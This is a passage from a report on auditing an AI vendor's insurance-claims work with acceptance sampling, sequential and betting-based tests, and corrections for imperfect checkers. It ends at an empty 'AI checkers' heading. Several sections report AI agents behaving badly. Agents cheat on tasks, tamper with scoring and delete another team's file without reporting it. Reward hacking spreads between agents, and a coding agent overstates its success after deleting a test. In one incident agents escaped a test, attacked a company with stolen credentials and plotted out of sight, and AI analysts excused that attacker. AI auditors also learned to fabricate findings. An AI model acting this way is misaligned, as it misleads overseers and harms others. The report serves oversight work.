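Besides an upper bound, the insurer needs a rule for deciding whether to accept the work. Factory inspectors solved this problem with an *acceptance plan*, which bases the decision on the sample. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines a plan by the batch size, the sample size and the acceptance number, which is the largest number of errors in the sample at which the client still accepts the batch. The insurer might re-check 200 claims, accept the month's work if it finds up to four errors and otherwise reject it.

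Any such rule can go wrong in two ways. The insurer may reject good work because the sample happened to contain too many errors, which inspectors call the *producer's risk*. It may also accept bad work because the sample happened to contain too few, which is the *consumer's risk*. The *operating curve* shows both risks by giving the probability of acceptance at each true error rate. The table compares the curve for this plan with the curve for a plan in which the insurer re-checks only 59 claims and rejects the month's work if any is wrong.

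| True error rate | Accepted: 200 claims, up to 4 errors | Accepted: 59 claims, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.6% | 74.4% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| 2% | 62.9% | 30.4% |
| 3% | 28.1% | 16.6% |
| 4% | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 4.8% |

Both plans catch the shortcut at least 95% of the time, but the 59-claim plan rejects an honest month 45% of the time, compared with about 5% for the 200-claim plan. The insurer pays $2,115 more a month for the larger sample, mainly to avoid rejecting honest work. That matters if the vendor loses its fee when a month is rejected, because a vendor that expects to lose its fee in nearly half of all honest months will charge more or leave.

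To design a plan, the client and the vendor choose an acceptable error rate and a rejectable one, and decide how often batches at each rate should be accepted. They then find the smallest sample that meets both targets. *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, a help page for the statistical software Minitab, uses 1.5% as the acceptable rate and 10% as the rejectable one. The client should accept at least 95% of batches at the acceptable rate and at most 10% of those at the rejectable rate. The smallest plan that meets both targets checks 52 items and accepts the batch if it finds no more than two errors.

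The plan offers little protection against batches with error rates between the two. A batch with 3% errors, twice the acceptable rate, passes about 80% of the time. Passing inspection at 1.5% therefore doesn't mean that at most 1.5% of the items are wrong. The insurer's own plan has the same limitation. If the insurer finds four errors and accepts the month, the upper bound on the error rate is still 4.5%.

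The client also has to decide in advance what it will do if it rejects a batch. Manufacturers inspect every item in a rejected batch, according to tianpan.co. That would cost the insurer more than it saves, so the insurer might instead withhold payment, draw a second sample under a rule both sides agreed on beforehand, or require the vendor to redo the month's claims.

### Planning a sample from published cheating rates

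A client that has never audited a vendor doesn't know what error rate to expect, so it might start from public tests of the model the vendor uses. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

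Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one case Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

If a model cheated at the same rate in a client's work, the zero-error formula would give the number of finished tasks the client must re-check to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of cheating.

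| Model | Runs with cheating | Re-checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |

The less often a model cheats, the more tasks a client has to re-check to catch it once. Five re-checks would very probably catch Grok 4.7 cheating, but a client using GPT-6.2 Astra could re-check 200 tasks and still have a 20% chance of finding no cheating.

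The scores are uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. The client would need 249 re-checks at the bottom of that range and 37 at the top.

A larger problem is that the client's work may be nothing like the test. An average over 25 scenarios can hide big differences between them. A model that cheated in half its runs on two scenarios and never on the other 23 would have an average cheating rate of 4%. A client whose tasks resemble those two could expect to find cheating within five re-checks, while a client whose tasks resemble the other 23 might never find any.

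The cheating rate also depends on the model's instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with different prompts. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the basic prompt and 8.5% with the strictest one, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. That difference would raise the number of re-checks needed from 8 to 34. A client that doesn't know what instructions its vendor gives the model can't tell which rate is closer to its own case.

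Results from different tests are also hard to combine. AISI ran each of several models 475 times on tests of hacking skill, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports a cheating rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Gray Swan's figure for the later GPT-6.2 Sol is 1.1%. The newer model may be more honest, or Gray Swan's tasks may be less likely to prompt cheating, but these two numbers aren't enough to tell which.

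A cheating rate also differs from an error rate, because an agent can follow every rule and still refuse a claim that the policy covers. The insurer could reasonably use a published score to choose the size of its first sample, then plan later audits from the errors it finds in its own claims.

### Errors that come in groups

AI errors can cluster. If the vendor's model misreads one hospital's price list, it may get every claim from that hospital wrong. Agents that work together can also copy each other's misconduct. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, running 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat offered limited protection, as 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected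 a teammate's cheat.

The earlier calculations still hold when wrong claims are clustered, as long as the insurer draws claims one by one from the whole month, because every set of 200 claims is then equally likely. They may not hold if the insurer draws whole batches, perhaps because the checker has to study a hospital's contract before judging any of its claims. The insurer may then learn little more from ten claims from one hospital than from the first.

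Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of items in each batch, and *r* is the correlation between items in the same batch. If *r* is 0, two items from the same batch are no more alike than two from different batches, and if *r* is 1, each batch is entirely right or entirely wrong.

The formula comes from adding variances. Each claim scores 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let *v* be the variance of one score. If the *m* claims in a batch are independent, their total has variance *mv*. If each pair has correlation *r*, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds *rv*, for a total of *mv* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). The design effect is the ratio of this variance to *mv*, which is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Dividing the number of re-checks by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would be equally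 informative.

Suppose the insurer re-checks 300 claims in 30 batches of 10, and the correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 300 claims give about as much information as 55 independent ones. The table shows the upper bound for different correlations if all 300 are right. The bounds for correlations between 0 and 1 are approximate, because the design effect describes variances, not the exact chance of a sample with no errors.

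| Correlation within a batch | Equivalent independent claims | Upper bound if no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Even a weak correlation nearly doubles the upper bound. At a correlation of 0.5, a sample of 300 with no errors can no longer rule out the shortcut's 5% error rate.

The insurer can estimate *r* from earlier audits in which it checked several claims from the same batch. Vaid's results give reason to expect some correlation when agents share their work, but they don't provide a value for insurance claims. Without an estimate, the safe course is to assume a correlation of 1 and count batches instead of claims.

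Checking fewer claims per batch and more batches often yields more information per dollar. Suppose it costs $60 to study a hospital's contract and $15 to re-check each of its claims, and the correlation between claims from the same hospital is 0.5. Checking ten claims from each of 30 hospitals costs $6,300 and is worth 55 independent claims. For the same money, the insurer could check two claims from each of 70 hospitals. The design effect would fall to 1.5, and the 140 claims would be worth about 93 independent ones.

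## Auditing a continuing stream of work

So far the insurer has fixed its sample size in advance and looked at the results once. In practice, claims arrive all year. The insurer re-checks 50 a week, looks at the results every week, and wants to act as soon as they look bad or ease off as soon as they look good. Each extra look increases the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion by chance. As before, the calculations assume the checker makes no mistakes.

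### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose the insurer raises an alarm whenever a week's 50 claims include three or more errors. An honest vendor with a 1% error rate sets off the alarm in 1.4% of weeks, but the chance of at least one false alarm over 52 weeks is 1 − 0.9862⁵², or about 51%.

Pooling the weeks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the vendor is taking the shortcut, so that 5% of claims are wrong, and the insurer stops checking as soon as the upper bound on the error rate drops below 5%. That happens after 59 claims with no errors, 93 with one, 124 with two, and so on. Each of these results has at most a 5% chance of occurring, but an insurer that stops at any of them has more than a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the vendor.

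| Claims re-checked so far | Most errors at which the insurer stops | Chance that it has wrongly cleared the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 11.7% |

The chance of rejecting a true hypothesis grows as long as the insurer keeps looking. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note that someone who continuously watches an ordinary significance test is certain to make this error eventually.

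### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the *sequential probability ratio test*, which lets the client evaluate the results so far after every item. The client first chooses two error rates to tell apart, here 1% for honest work and 5% for the shortcut. The client then keeps a running ratio of the probability of the results at a 5% error rate to their probability at 1%.

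The ratio starts at 1. A right claim multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and a wrong one by 0.05/0.01, or 5. If the ratio reaches 20, the insurer concludes that the vendor is taking the shortcut. If it falls to 1/20, the insurer concludes that the vendor is honest. Otherwise it re-checks another claim. With these limits, each kind of wrong verdict has at most a 5% chance, however often the insurer looks. (Wald's own approximate limits for 5% risks are slightly narrower, at 19 and 1/19.)

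The test clears the vendor if the first 73 claims checked are all right. Each error cancels out about 39 right claims, and three errors among the first 47 claims are enough to rule against the vendor. On average, the test needs about 115 re-checks if the vendor is honest and about 80 if it is taking the shortcut. A plan with a fixed sample size needs 181 re-checks to keep both risks at 5%.

The verdict is less useful if the true rate lies between the two rates the insurer chose. At 2.5%, the test is about equally likely to reach either verdict. The test also ends once it reaches a verdict, while the vendor keeps delivering claims. The insurer can start a new test after each favourable verdict, but each new test adds another chance of a false alarm.

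### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Harold Dodge, one of the Bell engineers who developed acceptance sampling, designed a plan in 1943 for production that never stops. It has two phases:

1. Check every item until *i* items in a row are right.
2. Then check a random fraction *f* of items. As soon as one is wrong, go back to the first phase.

The client corrects every error it finds. The amount of checking therefore depends on the vendor's error rate *p*, and Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out the calculation. The first phase lasts (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ) / (*p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ) items on average, and the second lasts 1/(*fp*). Dividing the items checked in both phases by all the items delivered gives the share checked:

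share checked = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

The remaining error rate is *p* times the share that nobody checks. The table applies both formulas to a plan with *i* = 100 and *f* = 2%.

| Vendor's error rate | Share of claims re-checked | Error rate after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 30% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 78% | 1.1% |

The remaining error rate peaks at about 2.1%. Better work starts with fewer errors, and worse work keeps the client in the full-checking phase, correcting most of the errors. Dodge called this peak the average outgoing quality limit.

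The plan suits a factory where checking is cheap. If the vendor took the shortcut, the insurer would spend about $116,000 a month on re-checks, nearly six times the vendor's bill. Even with an honest vendor, the insurer would return to full checking about twice a month, because a single error triggers it. Hryniewicz describes a later version, by Dodge and Mary Torrey, that returns to full checking only if a second error turns up within a set number of sampled items.

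Dodge's limit also depends on a constant error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan guarantees a different limit without that assumption. Hryniewicz gives it as (1 − *f*)/(1 + *if*), which is 33% for the insurer's plan. To reach it, a vendor would have to know which phase the insurer was in. It would deliver 100 correct claims to end the full checking, then get every claim wrong until the insurer caught an error. That would take 50 claims on average, so 49 of every 150 claims would go through uncorrected.

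Critics found this scenario unrealistic, and one compared the producer to an all-knowing "evil demon". They were probably right about factories, but a software vendor that receives every correction as soon as the insurer makes it could work out the phase quite easily. The insurer should therefore report corrections in batches, after the work is final.

### Betting against an error rate

The insurer may want an upper bound it can read at any time, without choosing a stopping rule. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. At 95% confidence, there is at most a 5% chance that even one bound is wrong, however long the series runs.

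The method uses imaginary bets. To test whether the error rate is 5%, the insurer starts with $1 and bets on each claim before re-checking it, at odds that would be fair if 5% of claims were wrong. At those odds, a $19 stake on the claim being right wins $1. If the rate is 5%, no betting strategy makes money on average. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is then at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would make the average outcome more than $1. This is *Ville's inequality*. An insurer that reaches $20 can therefore reject a 5% error rate with 95% confidence.

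Suppose the insurer always stakes 80% of its money on the next claim being right. A right claim increases its money by 0.8/19, or 4.2%, and a wrong one leaves it with a fifth of what it had. This stake makes the money grow fastest if the true error rate is 1%. The money is also the reciprocal of Wald's ratio, so the insurer again needs 73 right claims in a row to reach $20.

For an upper bound, the insurer places similar bets against every other possible error rate above 1%. In general, the money after *t* claims in the bet against rate *m* is the product

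(1 + λ₁(*X*₁ − *m*)) × (1 + λ₂(*X*₂ − *m*)) × … × (1 + λₜ(*X*ₜ − *m*))

where *X* is 1 for a wrong claim and 0 for a right one, and λ sets the size and direction of each bet. The upper bound is the highest rate against which the insurer has not yet reached $20. The table follows a month in which it finds one error in the second week and one in the fourth.

| Week | Right so far | Wrong so far | Money in the bet against 5% | Upper bound from betting | Fixed-sample upper bound |
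|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | $7.86 | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 99 | 1 | $11.87 | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 149 | 1 | $93.30 | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 198 | 2 | $140.80 | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The insurer can reject a 5% rate early in the third week. Being allowed to look every week loosens the final bound by about 0.7 percentage points. A bad guess at the vendor's true rate makes the money grow more slowly but doesn't raise the chance of a wrong bound. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adjust the bets as results come in and extend the method to samples drawn without replacement from a finite list, such as one month's claims.

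### Audit rates that vary by item

An insurer may want to re-check expensive claims more often than cheap ones. Suppose it re-checks 10% of 1,000 expensive claims and 1% of the other 9,000, and finds three errors among the expensive claims and one among the rest. The raw error rate is 4 in 190, or 2.1%. This overstates the error rate across all claims because expensive claims are overrepresented in the sample.

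*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by dividing each error by the chance that the insurer would check that claim:

estimated error rate = (1/*N*) × the sum of *L* × *R* / *q* over all *N* claims

Here *q* is the chance that the insurer checks a claim, *L* is 1 if it checks the claim and 0 otherwise, and *R* is 1 if the claim is wrong and 0 otherwise. Each expensive error counts as 10 and the cheap one as 100, so the estimate is 130 wrong claims, or 1.3%. The estimate is right on average because a wrong claim with a 10% chance of being checked counts as ten one time in ten and as zero otherwise, which averages to one. Every claim must have some chance of being checked, and the insurer must set that chance before it knows the result. Zhu and colleagues used the same weighting in their audits of AI agents. Each violation they found at an audit rate of 20% counts as five. The weights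 are correct only if the agent can't tell which items will be audited.

*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, NeurIPS 2024) brought this weighting into *anytime-valid risk control*, which aims to keep a system's average error below a limit at every moment while results are still coming in. For each item delivered, the method multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + λ(θ − *LR*/*q*), where θ is the limit.

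Low audit rates force the bettor to make smaller bets. If some claims have only a 1% chance of a check, an error found among them counts as 100, and λ can be no higher than about 0.01 or the bettor could end up in debt. At a constant audit rate of 1% and a limit of 5%, it would take about 5,990 delivered claims to reach $20, even if every re-checked claim was right. About 60 of those would be re-checked, almost the same as the 59 in the fixed-sample formula. But at the largest permitted stake, a single error found in a check would lose all the money, so a sensible bettor stakes less and needs more claims.

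Xu and colleagues also worked out how to divide a limited number of checks among items. If the auditor can predict well which items are wrong, each item's chance of being checked should be proportional to the standard deviation of its result, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for an item with a probability *p* of being wrong. A claim with a 10% chance of being wrong should therefore be about three times as likely to be checked as one with a 1% chance.

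The method was tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a system that gives each photograph a set of possible labels. The sets had to be as small as possible while leaving out the true label at most 10% of the time. The methods could check about 30% of the photographs. With the same number of checks, those guided by predictions got closer to the best safe setting than checking a random 30% or checking every photograph as it arrived. All the methods kept the chance of ever exceeding the 10% limit below 5%.

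### Letting earlier results guide the checks

An experienced reviewer who finds two errors in dental claims will want to look at more dental claims. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues developed a betting test for such audits, in which the auditor chooses each item based on earlier results and can stop at any time. The test checks whether the system performs below a set standard on any sizeable group of cases, defined in the experiments as at least 5% of the total. It doesn't estimate the average error rate, which can't be inferred from items chosen arbitrarily.

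The auditor bets against two claims. The first is that every such group meets the standard, and if the auditor wins that bet, it has found a weak group. The second is that the auditor's search will eventually find a weak group, and if the auditor wins that bet, the system has passed this particular audit. The auditor can start the second bet only after using up a search budget fixed in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test can pass a good system more often than it would wrongly pass a bad one.

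The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions and a simulated model that did badly on chemistry. The standard was 85% correct, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. Audits that adapted to earlier results found the weakness far more often than those with a sampling scheme fixed in advance. An auditor that already knew the weakness was in chemistry needed only about 15 to 25 questions. The fixed audits often passed the faulty model. This was correct by the test's definition, since those audits would not have found the weakness, but a client could easily mistake the pass for evidence that the model was sound.

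The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. The system's results matched those of human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Working from 81 notes, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. The insurer could use such a search to supplement a random sample and find a weak type of claim that isn't visible in the monthly average.

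### When the vendor changes the model

All these methods can mislead a client if the vendor replaces its model without saying so, because results from the old model are not evidence about the new one. Suppose the insurer has re-checked 1,200 claims over six months and found 12 errors. The vendor then switches to a cheaper model with a 5% error rate, and the next 200 re-checks find 10 errors. Pooling all the re-checks gives 22 errors in 1,400 claims and an upper bound of 2.2% on the error rate, less than half the new model's actual rate. The latest 200 claims alone give an estimate of 5% and an upper bound of 8.3%.

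A sequential test that never restarts has the same problem. If the insurer had kept updating Wald's ratio through those six months and ignored the lower limit, the good results would have lowered it so much that bringing it back to 1 would take about 720 re-checks of the new model's work, or more than 14 weeks at 50 a week.

If the vendor announces the change, the insurer should restart its count. If changes may go unannounced, it can use only its most recent re-checks or give older ones less weight. Relying less on older re-checks makes the estimate respond faster to a change but also makes it less precise. If the insurer uses only the last 50 re-checked claims and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is still 5.8%.

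Some delay is unavoidable. At a 5% error rate, 50 weekly re-checks find nothing 7.7% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). Since even an honest vendor's sample contains at least one error in about 40% of weeks, the insurer might wait for three errors in one week before suspecting a switch. It would then take 2.2 weeks on average to notice the switch, with a 9% chance of still not having noticed after four weeks. Each week of delay costs the insurer about $10,000 in extra errors. A smaller change takes much longer to find, with an average delay of about 13 weeks if the new model's error rate is 2%.

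The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure* avoids having to guess when the change happened. Before each re-check, the insurer starts a new bet that the vendor's work has got worse, with a fresh dollar, and keeps all the earlier bets running. A bet that began just after the switch carries no losses from the good months. The insurer needs to track only the total:

new total = (old total + 1) × 5 if the claim is wrong, or × 0.96 if it is right

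If the insurer raises an alarm when the total reaches $2,400, it will make on average at least 2,400 re-checks before a false alarm, which is a year's worth. After a long run of correct claims, the total settles near $24. If every twentieth re-checked claim were then wrong, the fifth error would set off the alarm, after 100 re-checks, or two weeks.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure directly to text and images, so nobody has to judge whether each item is right. The monitor learns from past items what may have changed and bets on seeing the same change in the next one. It uses a sample from before the change as its reference for normal output. The guarantee on false alarms holds only as that sample grows large, but 30 items were enough in the experiments. On three real datasets, including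 one from an AI system that writes up medical visits, these learning monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same rate of false alarms.

An insurer could run such a monitor on all 10,000 decisions a month without paying for any re-checks. An alarm would mean that something had changed, which might be the vendor's model or the mix of claims during flu season. A new model that wrote in the same style but made more mistakes might not trigger an alarm. The insurer would still need re-checks to find out whether the error rate had risen.

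After an alarm or an announced update, it makes sense to do those re-checks immediately, much as Dodge's plan begins with full checking. Ruling out a 5% error rate with the betting test takes 73 right claims in a row, which cost $1,095 to re-check. At the usual 50 a week, this would take the insurer about a week and a half. If the vendor changed its model every week, the upper bound on the error rate would never fall below 5.8%.

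## Judging the sampled items when the checker can be wrong

The sample sizes and bounds so far assume a checker that never makes a mistake. A real checker misses some wrong claims, which is why the example gives it a sensitivity of only 80%. It also has a *false-alarm rate*, the chance that it marks a correct claim as wrong. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate both depend on who does the checking and how.

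### Redoing, reviewing or asking another AI

The most expensive method is to have an expert decide the claim without seeing the vendor's answer. Suppose this is what the insurer's $15 pays for. The vendor's reasoning can't sway the expert, but experts make mistakes too. If the vendor and the expert each get 1% of claims wrong, and never the same ones, the expert is wrong in half of their disagreements. Somebody has to settle each disagreement before the insurer counts it as an error. The method works less well for work like legal summaries, because two good summaries of the same case will differ.

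Reviewing the vendor's answer is quicker and might cost $7. But a reviewer tends to follow the reasoning on the page and overlook what it leaves out. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of them. One agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted a test it failed to convert. A reviewer who read only the agent's summary would have approved the work.

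An AI checker might judge a claim for 20 cents, so the insurer could afford to have it read everything. But it may accept the other system's account of events. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had too much material to read, so it used AI to analyse the agents' records. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that one AI analyst failed to clearly call an attacker's use of stolen credentials malicious. Another suggested that even the first analyst's account might be too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was an unauthorised message board where the agents were plotting.

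None of these methods reveals which model produced an answer. For that, the client has to check the vendor's computation itself.

### How misses weaken the guarantee

If a share *p* of claims is wrong and the checker recognises a share *s* of the wrong ones (the checker's sensitivity), a random claim is a recognised error with probability *p* × *s*. When a sample contains no recognised errors, the insurer can calculate an upper bound on *p* × *s*, then divide it by *s* to get an upper bound on the error rate *p*.

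With a perfect checker, 299 clean re-checks bound the error rate at 1%. If the checker catches only 80% of errors, the bound rises to 1% / 0.8, or about 1.25%. Getting back to 1% takes 373 clean re-checks, which cost $1,110 more. If the insurer finds two errors in 200 claims, a checker with the same 80% sensitivity raises its upper bound from 3.1% to 3.9%.

Missed errors also make bad months look better. Under the shortcut, 5% of claims are wrong, but the checker recognises errors in only 4% of claims. The plan that accepts a month with up to four errors in 200 claims would then accept a month of shortcut work 9.5% of the time instead of 2.6%.

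Dividing by 0.8 works only as long as the checker's sensitivity stays at 80%. Suppose the checker notices every overpayment but never a wrongful refusal, and refusals make up a fifth of the errors. If the vendor then switches to a model whose mistakes are nearly all wrongful refusals, the sensitivity drops to almost zero, and more re-checks won't fix that. A second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Two checkers that each recognise 80% of errors independently will together recognise 96%, but if both miss the same errors, they will still recognise only 80%.

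### False alarms and the Rogan-Gladen correction

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when errors are rare, because there are so many correct claims to flag by mistake. The table shows what would happen if a checker with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate judged all of the month's claims.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Marked as wrong | 80 | 99 | 179 |

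Of the 179 reported errors, 99 (55%) are false alarms, so the vendor's error rate appears to be 1.8% instead of 1%. With a sample of 200, the acceptance plan would reject a month of honest work 29% of the time, compared with about 5% if the checker were perfect.

In a small sample, the insurer can remove most false alarms by having another expert review the claims that the checker marks as wrong. These average 3.6 of the 200 claims, so the second review costs about $54 a month. The vendor will help, since it has an incentive to contest false alarms. Misses are harder to remove because they are among the 196 or so claims that the checker approved, and the vendor has no reason to point them out.

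When a checker marks too many items for a second look, the client can correct the total instead. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate. The share of claims marked as wrong is the recognised errors plus the false alarms:

marked share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Solving for *p* gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

*p* = (marked share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, the correction gives (1.79% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 1%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for AI checkers, together with a confidence interval.

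The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.79 magnifies the chance variation in the marked share, and the false alarms add more variation. Even if the insurer knew *s* and *f* exactly, it would need nearly three times as many re-checks to estimate a 1% error rate as precisely as it could with a perfect checker. With 200 re-checks, the corrected rate would be negative whenever the checker marked fewer than two claims, which would happen in about one honest month in eight.

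The correction is less reliable when *s* and *f* are uncertain. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to an AI judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three human-labelled examples, and three of the four corrected results were below zero.

A checker's accuracy on one model's work also may not carry over to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined Youden's *J*, the difference *s* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a useless one. When the AI judge Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions, *J* was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Comparing two models using the same accuracy figures for both could favour the wrong one with high confidence. The insurer should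 therefore measure its checker's accuracy again whenever the vendor changes the model.

### Measuring the checker with planted errors

An ordinary audit can't reveal the checker's sensitivity, because nobody knows how many errors the checker missed. The insurer can measure sensitivity by planting errors. It takes claims that several experts have already decided, adds a mistake to some of them, such as a wrong amount or a refusal of something the policy covers, and mixes them into the sample. The checker must not be able to tell which claims the insurer planted, and the insurer excludes them from the vendor's error rate.

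If the checker recognises 40 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of its sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could be much lower. To allow for both uncertainties, the insurer can calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence, so that the chance of either being wrong is at most 5%. The lower bound on sensitivity is then 66%, and 299 clean re-checks bound the rate of recognised errors at 1.23%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an upper bound of about 1.85% on the error rate. Treating the 80% as exact would have given 1.25%.

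The insurer should also mix in claims that it knows to be correct, to measure false alarms and to stop the checker from learning to object to everything. Rosu and Wang (2026) saw this happen in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained AI auditors to investigate models with planted misbehaviour. Under their first two reward schemes, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. They then changed the reward to a comparison between two investigations, but still had to include models without planted misbehaviour to keep false alarms low.

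Planted errors measure the checker's sensitivity only to similar errors. The mistakes the insurer thinks to plant are probably easier to spot than those nobody has thought of, so the measured sensitivity is likely too high.

### Human checkers and rare errors

People are more likely to miss something they rarely come across. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search images of simulated baggage for target objects. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did.

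Later work found the same effect in experts. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a screening service's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The effect may be even stronger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

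*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one, but rarity had no clear effect on how well they could distinguish targets from other objects. Their demand for evidence rose more when they learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, a possible sign of publication bias, so the average effect may be too high. Inattention may also contribute to misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to it.

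It is uncertain how far these results apply to insurance claims. Searching an image takes seconds while reviewing a claim takes minutes, and some laboratory misses may just be hasty button presses. Claims reviewers also seldom receive immediate feedback. In some classification experiments without feedback, which Caruso and colleagues also discuss, people instead began to count more borderline cases as targets when clear ones became rare. A reviewer who did this would raise more false alarms as the vendor improved. The insurer's written definition of an error should help prevent this.

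Research on people who review the work of AI agents is mostly descriptive so far. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Some results looked complete until closer review showed that the agent had taken a shortcut, misaligned the data or used a flawed reference. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent. That fits the laboratory evidence, but their fieldwork doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss.

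The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and this also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead scattered 50 known targets among 250 ordinary images. Participants found more of the real targets without more false alarms, but the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan.

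Planting errors can therefore improve the checker's sensitivity as well as measure it, so a client that plants them only once can overestimate how many errors the checker usually catches. If the insurer adds 20 planted errors to its usual 200 claims, about 10% of the claims the checker sees are wrong. At Wolfe's miss rates, the checker would recognise 84% of the errors in that test but only 70% in an ordinary month, when 1% of claims are wrong. If the insurer plants errors in every sample, it measures the checker under the same conditions as its ordinary checks.

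### AI checkers

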